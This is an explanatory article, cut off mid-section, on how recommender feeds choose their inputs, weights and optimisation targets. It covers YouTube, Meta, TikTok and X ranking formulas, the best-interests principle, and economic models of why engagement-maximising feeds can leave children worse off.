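# Child wellbeing and what AI systems are built to optimise

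## What do an AI system's inputs, weights and target have to do with a child's wellbeing?

Child wellbeing means how well a child's life is going, including health, safety, relationships, development and the child's own view of their life. Artificial intelligence (AI) now bears on all of these. AI software picks the videos children watch, helps with their homework, and informs decisions that teachers, doctors and social workers make about them. UNICEF's *Snapshot of AI Usage and Concerns Among Children and Parents* (2026), a survey brief from the UN children's agency, reports that up to 50 per cent of surveyed children already use AI. One in ten turn to it for advice about things that worry them, and children are over three times more likely to use it than their parents or carers.

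Legal definitions of an AI system usually mention both its inputs and its objectives. The European Union's AI Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate predictions, content, recommendations or decisions, "for explicit or implicit objectives". The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, uses nearly the same wording. *Children & AI Design Code* (2025), a voluntary protocol from the British children's digital rights charity 5Rights Foundation, sets these definitions side by side. The word "implicit" matters because a company can build software that serves an objective it has never written down.

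People choose an AI system's inputs, weights and target, and none of these choices has to take a child's wellbeing into account. The inputs are the data that go in, the weights set how much each piece of data or each prediction counts, and the target, or objective, is the quantity the system should make as large or as accurate as possible.

### Picking the next video for a ten-year-old

A ten-year-old girl watches a video about sharks, and an app picks the next one for her. The app is using a recommender system, which is software that selects and orders content for each user. Its inputs are signals, meaning pieces of data about the user or the video. Some signals are implicit, which means the app records what she does without her stating a preference, such as how long she watched or when she swiped away. Others are explicit, as when she taps "show me less of this" or answers a survey question.

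The developers choose which signals to collect and use, so leaving out the girl's age is also their choice. The Digital Futures Commission's *Best Interests*, guidance for designers from a British research project, observes that companies often claim they cannot tell children from adults, even though their technology tracks users' behaviour closely. Without age as an input, the app treats the girl as it would an adult who likes sharks.

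The app then needs a way to compare videos. *Learned Ranking Function* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that Google deployed on YouTube. According to the paper, large video services first cut a huge library down to a short list of candidates. A model then predicts how the user would respond to each one, such as whether she would click and how long she would then watch.

Weights settle what happens when the predictions disagree. Suppose the app gives a prank video an 80 per cent chance that the girl will finish it and a 20 per cent chance that she would call it worth her time. For a second shark film the figures are 50 and 70 per cent. If finishing counts fully and the survey answer counts half, the prank video wins by 0.90 to 0.85. If both count fully, the shark film wins by 1.20 to 1.00. The predictions are the same in both cases, and only the developers' view of what matters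 has changed. (Engineers also use "weights" for the internal numbers of a neural network, which training sets automatically. Here the word has the narrower meaning.)

*Recommending What Video to Watch Next* (Kumthekar, Nath and colleagues, 2019) presented a Google ranking system for a video platform with "multiple competing ranking objectives". The system predicted both satisfaction and engagement, meaning measured use such as clicks and time spent. Engineers combined the predictions in a weighted sum and tuned the weights by hand, according to KDnuggets' *How YouTube is Recommending Your Next Video* (2019), a summary for practitioners. Five years later, a system from Wu and colleagues used predictions of short-term behaviour to optimise the list of recommendations directly for "long-term user satisfaction". This changes the human decision but doesn't remove it, because somebody still has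 to define long-term satisfaction and choose the data that represent it.

Developers set the app's purpose through its target. They could aim for the most minutes watched tonight, the most days on which the girl comes back, or the most videos that she later rates as worthwhile. Each target would lead the app to show her different videos, even with the same library and signals. Developers can only optimise for a purpose that they can turn into a number. A campaigner's speech, published by the Council of Europe, therefore goes too far in calling the digital world "a system that can be engineered and optimised for any purpose", although it is right about who is responsible.

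### Why developers need proxies

A proxy is a measurable stand-in for something harder to measure. Watch time is a common proxy because people tend to watch more of what they like, and an app can immediately count the minutes for every user. Nobody can count the benefit to a child in the same way.

*SaFRO* (2026), a paper on search in short-video apps, describes why user satisfaction is hard for developers to measure. Clicks are plentiful but show only superficial engagement. Long-term retention (whether users keep coming back) is a better sign of satisfaction, but the data are coarse, noisy and slow to arrive. The researchers therefore trained a model to estimate satisfaction with each search from what users did next. For example, if a user had to reword a query, the first search counted as giving no satisfaction.

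That is a better proxy than a click, but it is still based on behaviour, and the paper concerns users in general. A ten-year-old who finds a video on her first search and plays it to the end would score well on this kind of measure, even at midnight on a school night. Satisfaction with a service is different from wellbeing, so a developer who moves from clicks to satisfaction gets closer to measuring wellbeing but still doesn't measure it.

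### Systems that children use and systems that affect them

Feeds, chatbots and tutoring programs have children as users. Other systems affect children who may never see them, such as a score that flags a family to a child protection agency or software that helps set an exam grade. 5Rights Foundation counts a system as having an impact on children in any of five situations:

- Developers trained it on children's data.
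- It shapes a child's experience of a service, for instance by timing the notifications that bring the child back.
- Children are likely to engage with it, directly or indirectly, as with a search engine or a surveillance camera.
- Its outputs are likely to affect children, as when health software selects the groups for a vaccination scheme.
- It influences adults' decisions about children, as when a school uses a tool that predicts academic potential.

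The three choices arise in every case, but the child's position differs a good deal. The table compares the video app with a tool for predicting academic potential.

| | Next-video app | Tool that predicts academic potential |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Viewing history, skips, survey answers | Test results, monitoring of behaviour |
| Weights | How much finishing a video counts against a survey answer | How much a test result counts against recorded behaviour |
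| Typical target | As much watch time or satisfaction as possible | As small a gap as possible between prediction and later results |
| Who acts on the output | The child | A teacher or school |
| What the child can do | Skip, complain, close the app | Often nothing, unless an adult explains the prediction |

An accurate prediction can still do harm, because accuracy is itself a proxy for a good decision about the child. If a school gives less help to pupils with low predicted potential, the prediction may come true partly because they got less help, and the tool will look accurate.

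### What wellbeing includes, and why it resists measurement

Researchers have not agreed on a definition of child wellbeing. Some locate it in what children think and feel about their lives. Others ask whether children have what they need, or whether they are gaining the skills for later life. OECD's *Measuring what matters most for children* combines these approaches: a child is doing well who can live a good childhood now and is developing the abilities for a good future. It groups the outcomes into four areas:

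- material outcomes, such as food, housing, books and access to the internet;
- physical health and development;
- social, emotional and cultural outcomes, from feeling safe and loved to mental health and a sense of identity;
- cognitive development and education.

Part of a child's wellbeing is subjective. OECD's *Why and how to measure children's subjective well‑being* (2026) divides this part into children's judgement of their lives, the emotions they experience, and "eudaimonia", a sense that what they do is worthwhile and that they have support and some autonomy. Asking parents is a weak substitute for asking children, because children's priorities often differ from what adults assume.

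The first obstacle to using wellbeing as a target is time. An app can log a child's viewing the same evening, but the effect of a year of such evenings on sleep, friendships or reading may take the year to appear. An hour that a child enjoys now may also displace one that would have served her better in the long run.

Causes are also hard to separate. Families, friends, schools and neighbourhoods all shape how a child is doing, so the OECD's *A comprehensive approach to child digital well-being* recommends studying children's digital lives together with the rest of their lives. A girl who becomes unhappy in the month after an app changes its ranking may be reacting to the app or to a bully at school.

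How to ask children about their wellbeing depends on their age. According to the OECD, a single question about life satisfaction on a scale of 0 to 10 works reasonably well from about age 15. Children of 10 to 12 need several simpler questions, and younger ones struggle to judge their lives as a whole, though they can report how they feel at the moment. Subjective wellbeing also tends to fall as children enter adolescence. A child who joins a service at 11 may well report less satisfaction at 13 even if the service had no effect, so a simple before-and-after comparison would be misleading.

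Much of the existing research cannot overcome these problems. DJI (2026), a paper from the German Youth Institute, points out that studies typically cover one country at one point in time. Most also rely on people's own reports of their media use, which match objective measures only weakly.

### The best interests of the child

Article 3 of the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child provides that in all actions concerning children "the best interests of the child shall be a primary consideration". The UN Committee on the Rights of the Child, which monitors the Convention, published the official interpretation in *General comment No. 14* (2013). The Committee reads "concerning" broadly, to include measures that affect children indirectly, and asks for more detailed procedures where the impact is major. The principle can therefore cover a risk score that no child ever sees as well as a child's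 feed.

"Primary" means that the child's interests rank above ordinary considerations but don't always decide the matter. In adoption they are "paramount" and do decide it. In other decisions, other people's rights can prevail, but the decision-maker must then explain which considerations outweighed the child's interests and why.

The method resembles a ranking system. A decision-maker identifies the relevant elements, gives each concrete content and assigns each a weight. The Committee's list includes the child's views, identity, family ties, safety, vulnerability, health and education. But the weights are supposed to vary from child to child, and the decision-maker must explain them and allow for review as the child grows. A recommender system that applies one formula to millions of users does none of this by default. The Convention also protects children as a group, and *The best interests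 of the child in the digital environment* (Livingstone, Cantwell and colleagues, 2024) considers this group protection the more obvious application to digital services.

A child's wishes are part of the assessment and count for more as the child matures, but they do not decide it. UNICEF's *Children’s Best Interests in Digital Policy and Practice* (2026) reports on consultations with 209 children in seven countries. Many of them first took "best interests" to mean the things that interested them, such as games, videos and friends. The sample was not representative, and the phrase was hard to translate. Still, a developer makes a similar mistake by treating what a child watches as evidence of what is good for her.

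The principle also doesn't mean doing what the parents want. Under the Convention, an adult's judgement of a child's best interests cannot override the child's rights, and the Committee notes that parents in custody disputes have used the phrase to defend their own interests. Livingstone and colleagues give a digital example in which strong default privacy protection may keep children safer than parental surveillance, which can cut a child off from information.

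Companies' use of the term is more contested. The Digital Futures Commission asks designers to give children's wellbeing and development "at least equal consideration" to business interests. This is a weaker standard than the Committee's, which does not allow the child's interests to be treated as equal to all other considerations. Livingstone and colleagues argue that states, not companies, must determine what is in children's best interests, and that companies must act on that determination. They criticise Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, for a "best interests" framework in which half of the six considerations refer to families, parents and guardians and none mentions an independent determination.

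Best interests, rights and wellbeing overlap but are not the same. Mahomed, Aitken and colleagues (2023), in *AI, Children's Rights, & Wellbeing*, reviewed 13 international frameworks and found that many neither defined wellbeing nor distinguished it from rights. A child whose rights everyone respects may still be miserable, and a company could comply with every rule on children's data without learning anything about how its young users are doing.

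### How children differ from adults as users

The Committee says children's interests have special status because of children's dependency, maturity, legal status and frequent "voicelessness". For the design of AI systems, the most important differences between children and adults are in self-control, the ability to see through persuasion, and how quickly they change.

A feed that is hard to leave demands self-control, which children are still developing. The OECD counts the regulation of emotions among the skills that make up a child's wellbeing, and cites evidence that self-control in childhood helps to determine health in adulthood. In UNICEF's consultations, a child in California aged 10 to 13 described not noticing two hours go by, and a Brazilian teenager compared TikTok to a shopping mall where "you don't see the time". UNICEF did not ask adults about this, and adults lose track of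 time too, so these accounts do not show how much larger the problem is for children.

Many of the adolescents recognised that companies design platforms to hold their attention, but some still blamed themselves for overuse. Not all of the children connected the harms they met online with the platforms' business models. Data protection law similarly assumes that children may be less aware of the risks and of their rights when they hand over personal data. 5Rights Foundation (2026), a campaign group, goes further and argues that AI systems built to maximise engagement can exploit children's developmental vulnerabilities. This claim does not establish how often that happens or which children it affects.

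Older children can be more at risk than younger ones. 5Rights Foundation's design code points out that a 15-year-old uses more services than a five-year-old, with less supervision, and may face greater danger in many more settings. Children also change as they develop, so according to the code, a system that predicts a 16-year-old's behaviour from data collected at age eight will be neither fair nor reliable.

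## What are feeds that children use built to maximise?

Most large feeds rank posts by a score that adds up predictions of what the user will do next, such as like, comment or keep watching. The company then tests changes to the formula and keeps those that improve a number it has chosen, such as time spent or daily users. It therefore sets the feed's objective both in the formula and in the measure it uses to test changes. The public TikTok and X formulas score predicted behaviour. YouTube says it also counts satisfaction. Meta agreed in August 2026 to let teenagers choose a feed without personalised ranking.

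### How a feed ranks posts

X, formerly Twitter, is not a children's service, but its code shows in detail a procedure that other large feeds share in outline. In August 2026 the company published the code behind its "For You" feed, including the configuration of its ranking model, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walk through that code, sets out the steps:

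1. The system gathers candidates. X collects a few thousand posts, some from accounts the user follows and some that a model picks out as promising for that user.
2. A model predicts how the user would respond to each post. X's model makes about sixty predictions, including the chance of a like, a reply, a mute or a report, and the number of seconds the user will spend looking.
3. The system multiplies each prediction by its weight.
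4. It adds up the results, which gives each post a single score.
5. It sorts the posts by score and shows those at the top. X selects 50 and shows 35, because later checks will remove some.

Steps 3 and 4 amount to one line of arithmetic:

score = (weight 1 × prediction 1) + (weight 2 × prediction 2) + …

Companies also adjust the score after adding it up, so the weights show much, but not all, of what a company wants from a feed. X lowers the score of a second or third post by the same author, multiplies the scores of posts from accounts the user doesn't follow by 0.75, and reshuffles the results for variety. Other platforms make adjustments to limit harmful content, according to the eSafety Commissioner's *Recommender Systems* (2026), a position paper from Australia's online safety regulator.

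The regulator's list of possible inputs includes age, location, time of day and browsing on other websites. But a platform that knows a viewer is 14 and that it is midnight may use those facts only to predict more accurately what will keep a 14-year-old watching at that hour.

### Two videos for a 14-year-old

Suppose a feed has two videos it could show a 14-year-old boy. Video A is a science clip, and video B compares people's bodies. The developers have set weights of 1 for a like, 10 for a comment and 0.02 for each second watched. All the numbers in this example are invented.

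| | Weight | Prediction for A | Points for A | Prediction for B | Points for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Comment | 10 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.40 |
| Seconds watched | 0.02 | 20 | 0.40 | 45 | 0.90 |
| Score | | | 0.60 | | 1.36 |

The feed shows B. The boy is more likely to like A, but B gains 0.50 points over A from longer viewing time and 0.30 from extra comments. The formula counts a comment the same whether he is delighted or distressed when he writes it.

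Suppose the company asked viewers like him a day later whether each video had been worth their time, and 70 per cent said yes for A but only 30 per cent for B. Those answers could not affect the ranking, because the formula has no term for them. Even if the model predicted every like, comment and second of viewing perfectly, B would still rank above A.

### The test that decides which changes survive

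Companies change their ranking formulas all the time, and commonly use A/B tests to decide which changes to keep. In an A/B test, a company shows two versions of its service to randomly chosen groups of users and compares the results. Because the groups are random, a clear difference between them is probably due to the change. X's code includes a tool for a related kind of experiment. It assigns every pairing of a post and a viewer to one of 100 fixed groups, so that X can withhold a chosen percentage of pairings and see the effect. JOPR found the percentage set to zero by default.

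The metric a company uses to judge changes to its feed matters as much as the weights in the formula. Suppose an engineer wants the feed to stop showing video B and adds a prediction of the survey answer to the formula, with a weight of 2. Video A now scores 0.60 + 1.40 = 2.00 and video B scores 1.36 + 0.60 = 1.96, so the feed shows A. In an A/B test, viewers similar to the boy watch the first video for about 20 seconds under the new formula and 45 under the old one. A company that keeps only changes that raise watch time will reject the new formula, while a company that judges by survey answers will keep it.

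A feed's ranking formula might contain no term for time spent, but if the company has for years kept only the changes that raised time spent, the feed will be good at raising it. In that case, knowing the formula's weights is not enough to know the feed's objective.

The metric is often an average over all users, so a change that pleases adults can pass regardless of its effect on 14-year-olds, unless the company looks at their results separately. A test of a few weeks is also too short to detect slow effects on sleep or friendships.

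### YouTube: from views to watch time to satisfaction

In March 2012, YouTube changed how it recommended videos and how it measured success. Until then it had focused on views, which a video could get with a misleading title. YouTube's *Changes to Related and Recommended Videos* (2012) introduced the new approach by asking readers whether they would recommend the 20 television shows they had flipped through or the ones they had actually watched.

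Cristos Goodrow, a YouTube engineering executive, later told Businessworld that the switch from views to time spent was scary. Views fell by almost 20 per cent in a day. A launch test based on views would have blocked the change, so YouTube had to decide that views no longer mattered most. Watch time then rose sharply, and most of the videos with misleading titles and thumbnails started to disappear. YouTube adopted watch time to fix clickbait, and by his account it worked, although the metric has since become a common example of what is wrong with feeds.

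In a later post to creators about watch time, YouTube said it was "optimizing for how a video contributes to a longer viewing session". Under that rule, a video that answers a child's question, so that she stops watching and goes to bed, is worth less than one that leads her to watch four more.

That rule no longer applies. A spokeswoman told Fortune (2019) that YouTube had changed its recommendation system in 2016 to "focus on satisfaction", which it measured through viewer surveys, shares, likes and dislikes. But Fortune also reported that YouTube had two newer company metrics, total time on the site and "quality watch time", which influenced much more than recommendations. YouTube was therefore still judging itself partly by time three years after the change.

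Goodrow told Tubefilter (2021), "After responsibility, the most important thing for the recommendation system is satisfaction." YouTube's position was similar in 2025, though clicks and watch time still counted too. Search Engine Journal reported that YouTube's representative Todd Beaupré described trying to understand how viewers feel as well as what they do, and said that the home page should offer each person whatever will make them happy that day.

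Satisfaction is a better target than views, and using it could change the result in the two-video example. But YouTube has described the signals it uses without saying how much weight each one gets. A survey answer could count for almost nothing or for more than an hour of viewing, and either would be consistent with everything the company has said.

### Facebook and Instagram: interactions and minutes

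In 2018 Facebook reweighted its feed towards what it called "meaningful social interactions", and it later revised those weights. Interactions are still a form of engagement, even though the name suggests a measure of quality. A quarrel in the comments, for example, contains many interactions.

More recent evidence about Meta comes from a Los Angeles trial in which the plaintiff, a young woman, claimed that Instagram and YouTube were deliberately addictive. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, testified in February 2026 that increasing engagement time on Instagram wasn't the company's goal, according to Semafor's *Meta CEO testifies in landmark social media addiction trial* (2026). California Insider's *Meta Chief Zuckerberg Testifies in High-Stakes Social Media Addiction Trial* reports that he said he had at some point decided he didn't want teams to have specific goals around time,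 reasoning that "if something is valuable, people will do it more."

The internal documents shown at the trial complicate that account:

- In 2015, a document showed a goal of increasing the time that 10-year-olds spent on Instagram, according to WBHM's *Zuckerberg grilled about Meta’s strategy to target ‘teens’ and ‘tweens’*. The app's minimum age is 13. Zuckerberg answered questions about the documents of that year by saying that he didn't remember the context of an email from more than ten years ago.
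- Most of the documents that focused on time spent dated from 2017 or 2018, which is consistent with a later change of policy.
- In 2022, Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, wrote in a performance review that his primary goal was to keep the app culturally relevant, "as measured by time, and sharing, particularly with teens".
- Later "milestones" had average daily use of Instagram rising from 40 minutes in 2023 to 46 minutes by 2026, as Daily Journal reported. Zuckerberg disputed the plaintiff's claims about these benchmarks.

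A milestone could be a forecast rather than an instruction, and none of these documents contains a ranking formula. Mosseri's review is harder to reconcile with the testimony, because it lists time as a measure of success and identifies teenagers as the most important users. Zuckerberg's distinction between creating value and increasing time spent also makes less practical difference than it seems to, because a company that treats time spent as the sign of value will approve much the same changes as one that simply wants more time.

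### TikTok's leaked formula

In December 2021 the New York Times described an internal TikTok document with the heading "TikTok Algo 101". A company spokeswoman confirmed that it was authentic and said that its purpose was to explain the algorithm to employees without technical training, according to the passage quoted in Pixel Envy's *That Secret TikTok Document Obtained by the New York Times*. The document gives this formula:

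P(like) × V(like) + P(comment) × V(comment) + E(playtime) × V(playtime) + P(play) × V(play)

The published accounts do not define the letters. The natural reading is that P is the predicted probability of an action, E is the expected viewing time and V is the value that TikTok places on each. If so, the formula would have the same form as the one in the two-video example, with an extra term for whether the user plays the video at all. Gizmodo reported that the document described the equation as "highly simplified", so TikTok's real system had more terms even then.

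The document also gave the formula's "ultimate goal", which was to increase daily active users by getting more people to return and by lengthening each visit, according to the report quoted in *The suprisingly familiar character of the TikTok algorithm* (Carrigan, 2021). This evidence is unusually direct because a single document gives both the terms of the score and the company's reason for wanting a high one. The document is five years old, though, and TikTok may have changed both since.

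### X's published weights

X's code gives numerical weights. Those below are from August 2026, as reported by JOPR and by Social Media Today, which drew on a Business Insider reporter's analysis.

| Predicted response | Weight |
|---|---|
| Copying the link to the post | 20 |
| Replying, quoting, or sharing by private message | 5 |
| Following the author | 4 |
| Reposting | 1 |
| Liking | 0.5 |
| Each second spent on the post | 0.004 |
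| Blocking the author | −31 |
| Tapping "not interested" | −43 |
| Muting the author | −59 |
| Reporting the post | −234 |

X multiplies these weights by the predicted probabilities of one viewer's responses. The formula doesn't count the likes or reports a post has already received, so the widespread claim that one report cancels 468 likes (234 divided by 0.5) is wrong. Reports are rare, so their predicted probability is tiny and needs a large weight to have any effect. According to JOPR, comments in the code give this as one reason why the weights differ. A large weight therefore doesn't prove that a company cares greatly about that response.

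With X's weights for likes, replies and seconds watched, invented video A would score 0.18 and video B 0.41, so B would win again. If the model also predicted a 1 per cent chance that the boy would tap "not interested" on B, B's score would fall by 0.43, to just below zero. These figures use the raw weights, and X's adjustments would alter the real scores. An explicit signal can thus outweigh a good deal of watching, but only if the model predicts that the boy might tap the button. Many teenagers who would later say that a video had wasted their time may never tap it.

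The weight X gives to predicted replies shows how a single number can shape a feed. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) describes a study that recorded the feeds of 715 American users of X in late 2024. Replies made up only 6.8 per cent of their interactions, but the algorithm seemed to learn more from replies than from more common actions, and people often replied to posts that clashed with their stated values. Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, confirmed that the prediction of replies had been the largest contributor to what he called ragebait. He said that in July 2026 X gave that prediction a "15x boost" for friends' posts, and that this cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. By JOPR's reading of the code, the increase is only fourfold, because X adds 15 to the usual weight of 5 when two users follow each other.

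X has changed its weights since August. Mick, who reads each release of the code with the help of an AI model, reports in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* that by early December the penalty for "not interested" had grown from 43.2 to 55.72, and the weight of a like from 0.5 to 0.708. The penalty therefore fell from about 86 times the weight of a like to about 79 times. X has also begun to label posts that fish for replies, and its code describes leaving predicted replies out of those posts' scores, although Mick could not confirm that this was in operation.

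Companies often revise the weights in their feed formulas. Twitter updated its file of weights soon after first publishing its formula in 2023, as the Knight First Amendment Institute noted. If a regulator or parent studies a company's weights in August, those weights may no longer describe the feed by December.

### What companies say about teenagers' feeds in 2026

YouTube says that it now ranks videos differently for teenagers. YouTube's *Best practices for teen content* tells creators that the service ranks high-quality videos higher in teenagers' recommendations and reduces repeated recommendations of low-quality ones. YouTube's principles for teen content warn against get-rich-quick content and aggressive behaviour, among other things. Google's *Empowering Canadian Families* says that the company developed the principles with child development experts and that the principles "actively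 steer" recommendations towards enriching and age-appropriate videos.

This is a change in kind, because somebody has judged what is good for teenagers without relying on what they click. How much it matters depends on how much quality adds to a clip's score. If it adds 0.1 to the science clip's score, the body comparison clip still scores higher, by 1.36 to 0.70.

Meta's changes come from an August 2026 settlement with US state attorneys general. Teenagers on Instagram and Facebook will be able to choose a feed that Meta's recommendation systems don't personalise and keep it as their default, according to Meta's *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026). Meta will remind them of the option from time to time, and parents can require it. The Star's *Factbox-What Meta agreed to in US teen safety settlement* (2026) reports that the company has four months after the settlement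 takes effect to provide this feed.

Teenagers keep the personalised feed unless they choose the new one, which is ranked without predicting their personal behaviour. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) reports that Meetali Jain of the advocacy organisation Tech Justice Law objected to this. She said the settlement relied too much on parental controls and didn't confront "default algorithms designed to keep kids from leaving the platforms". But Mick Tobin of the Young People's Alliance, a youth advocacy group, welcomed the option as something young people had demanded for years.

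The settlement's other terms mostly change features around the ranking rather than the ranking itself. Meta will hide like counts from teenagers by default, but it can still count the likes and use them as a signal. It will also set a default limit of two hours a day across both apps, which only a parent can lift. This limits how much of a teenager's time the feeds can take up, but Meta can still fill the two hours with whatever scores highest. The limit is also well above the 46 minutes a day in Instagram's milestone for 2026, which is an average across users in general. It will therefore mainly affect teenagers who use the apps far more than most people do.

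## Why can giving children more of what they engage with leave them worse off?

Engagement shows what held a child's attention, which can differ both from what she wanted and from what was good for her. A feed that doesn't account for the difference will show her more of whatever is hard to stop watching. In economic models, this could harm users even if the company means well, and studies of adults support parts of these models. Applying them to children still takes a lot of inference.

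### What a viewing record leaves out

Engagement-based ranking relies on what economists call revealed preference, the assumption that people's choices show what they want. If a girl watches a video to the end, the company infers that she wants another like it. This is a reasonable starting point, because companies have far more records of behaviour than survey answers, and people don't always act as they say they will.

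In the 1970s the economist Amartya Sen argued that nobody can infer preferences from actions alone. *Recommended Selves* (2026), a philosophy paper on recommender systems, quotes his view that other sources are necessary, "including introspection and discussion". An app records the same 40 minutes whether a girl watches make-up videos because she loves them, because she is putting off her homework, or because she wants to keep up with her classmates.

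*Recommended Selves* also cites an experiment in which the economists Allcott, Gentzkow and Song let people set hard-to-override limits on their own phone use. The economists concluded that people consume more digital media than they would have chosen in advance. Someone who wants such a limit has a preference that her viewing record doesn't show.

### The impulsive self and the reflective self

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares a feed to a party host who refills a bowl of crisps after a guest empties it. The guest may be delighted, or may have been hoping the host would take the bowl away. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would probably have been right.

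Kleinberg and colleagues model each user as having two selves. The impulsive self reacts only to the current item, and if the item appeals to it, the user moves on to the next one without considering whether to leave. The reflective self thinks ahead, but it decides only when the item doesn't appeal to the impulsive self. The model treats the reflective self's preferences as the user's real ones. It also assumes that the company wants its users to be happy but can see only how long users stay, so the problem it describes doesn't depend on the company being greedy.

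In a simplified model, each item a user watches has a probability p of hooking her into watching another. The average session is then 1 + p + p² + …, or 1/(1 − p) items. She watches two items on average if p is 0.5, and ten if the company raises p to 0.9. If each item leaves her worse off by 0.1, because on reflection she would rather be doing something else, her loss grows from 0.2 to 1.0 while the company's engagement metric improves fivefold.

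### Users who foresee the problem and quit

In the full model, the user gets something out of the feed and can refuse to open it. After each item there is a probability q that her reflective self still wants more, so she wants 1/(1 − q) items on average. Each of these is worth v to her, minus W, the value of what she would otherwise be doing. Once she has had enough, she remains stuck until an item fails to hook her. That takes another p/(1 − p) items on average, each of which costs her W. This gives two formulas:

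session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The simplified calculation gives the same session length as the full model with q set to zero. In an invented example of the full model, v is 3, W is 1 and q is 0.5. The user wants two items and gains 4 from them.

| p | Items she wants | Extra items | Session length | Net value to her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
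| 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 2 | 9 | 11 | −5 |

The session in the last row never happens in the model, because the user can estimate beforehand what a visit will be worth to her. She stays away, which Kleinberg and colleagues call going "cold turkey". As the company raises p, it sees sessions grow steadily from two items to six, and then she stops visiting. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when a company can change only p, sessions are longest at the point where the user gains nothing. A user who can make this estimate can lose all the benefit of the feed, but on average she is never worse off than without the feed.

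The company cannot tell from session length alone that this is happening. If it makes its content more worthwhile by raising q to 0.75 and leaves p at zero, the average session grows from two items to four and the net value doubles to 8. If it instead raises p to two-thirds, the average session also grows to four items, but the net value halves to 2. Both changes would look equally successful in an A/B test that measures only session length.

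Kleinberg and colleagues show that maximising engagement still gives users close to the best result if none of the content is very hard to stop watching and all of it is about equally valuable. Features matter too. In the model, autoplay raises p because it gives the reflective self fewer chances to step in, and a reminder to take a break lowers p.

### Can children foresee a bad session and avoid it?

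If the user lacks foresight, the outcome in the last row of the table becomes possible. She watches 11 items, 9 of which she didn't want, and loses 5, while the company records its best result yet. The argument that children are at special risk therefore depends heavily on whether they can predict such a session and stay away.

Some teenagers expect to spend longer on digital media than they intend, but use it anyway. In the focus groups that *Adolescents' Perspectives on Self‐Regulation and Need for Change in Digital Media Use* describes, adolescents often reported exceeding their own limits. One said, "I don't even plan anymore because I know I'll go over it". The adolescents found it easier to stop when they had to eat or go somewhere.

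Experiments with money suggest that younger people give less weight to the future. In *Age and educational track influence adolescent discounting of delayed rewards*, Lee, de Groot and colleagues (2013) asked 622 Dutch adolescents aged 12 to 17 to choose between a smaller sum now and €50 later. Older adolescents were more willing to wait, although the pattern varied by school type. *The neurodevelopment of delay discounting for monetary rewards in pre-adolescent children* also reports that children chose the immediate reward more often than adults did.

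However, self-control doesn't improve steadily with age. *An Evaluation of Dual Systems Theories of Adolescent Delinquency* followed a group of young people from age 11 to 20. Their average self-regulation score fell from 6.05 at 11 to 5.26 at 15, then rose to only 5.61 by 20. Sensation-seeking peaked at 15, but *Beyond stereotypes of adolescent risk taking* warns against confusing a taste for excitement with poor impulse control. A 15-year-old who picks a stunt video may want it on reflection as well as on impulse.

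Direct comparisons of teenagers and adults on social media have found only a modest difference. *Youths’ sensitivity to social media feedback* (da Silva Pinho, Céspedes Izquierdo and colleagues, 2024) analysed how likes on Instagram affected how soon people posted again. Adolescents were 44 per cent more sensitive to likes than adults in their thirties. But individuals varied so much that the statistical effect was small (0.08 standard deviations), and the two groups overlapped almost completely. In a separate experiment, adolescents' mood fell further than adults' when their likes dropped. Both results concern reactions to likes on people's own posts, so they don't show how strongly a feed of other people's videos hooks a teenager.

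One study of TikTok comes closer to what the model describes. The researchers separated the amount of use from "self-control failure", meaning use that conflicts with the user's own goals. *Taming the endless scroll*, a research review, reports that among 249 middle-school students, self-control failure had a correlation of 0.53 with putting off bedtime, compared with 0.28 for general use. Self-control failure was also associated with lower wellbeing. These are correlations, and unhappy or tired children may find it harder to stop.

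None of these studies measured p for children and adults on the same feed, or tested whether children are slower to give up an app they regret using. The claim that the model's losses are larger for children is therefore an inference, though a plausible one. The model also assumes that the reflective self's judgment is the right standard for what is good for the user. This assumption is weaker for a ten-year-old, who may calmly decide to stay up late because she doesn't yet know how losing sleep will affect her.

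### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, describes a wider problem with proxies. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) gives the usual wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

One cause is the way feeds select videos. A video's watch time can be treated as its value to the viewer plus an error, which includes how hard it is to stop watching. Watch time may be a fair guide to value across ordinary videos, but a feed picks only the videos with the highest predicted watch time, and many of those rank highest because their errors are large.

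*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows mathematically that how much this matters depends on how common extreme errors are. If the errors follow a bell curve, the measure loses its connection to the goal only slowly. If extreme errors are more common than that, pushing the measure higher can eventually make the result worse. In that case, even a measure with a 0.99 correlation with the goal is safe only for picking roughly the top 14 per cent of items. Picking the top 1 per cent safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. X shows 35 posts out of a few thousand candidates, which is about 1 per cent.

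Some evidence from platform companies is consistent with errors of this kind, though nobody has established that watch time on children's feeds has them. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) collects published and leaked findings, following a workshop with experts from seven large platforms. In one internal Facebook analysis, users were less likely to rate very high-reach posts "good for the world" and more likely to rate them "bad for the world". Mark Zuckerberg wrote in 2018 that people engage more with content close to the limit of what Facebook allows, "even when they tell us afterwards they don't like the content".

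The other cause is that people adapt what they post to the measure being optimised, as YouTube found with misleading titles. In 2019 Facebook found that people outside the United States, mainly in Kosovo and Macedonia, were running many of its most popular pages for American identity groups. Their main tactic was to copy posts that had already drawn high engagement.

### When watching shapes the next feed

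Kleinberg and colleagues assume that a user's tastes stay fixed and that what she watches doesn't change what comes next. But *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) explains that what a real feed shows affects what people do, and that their behaviour becomes the training data that determines what the feed shows next.

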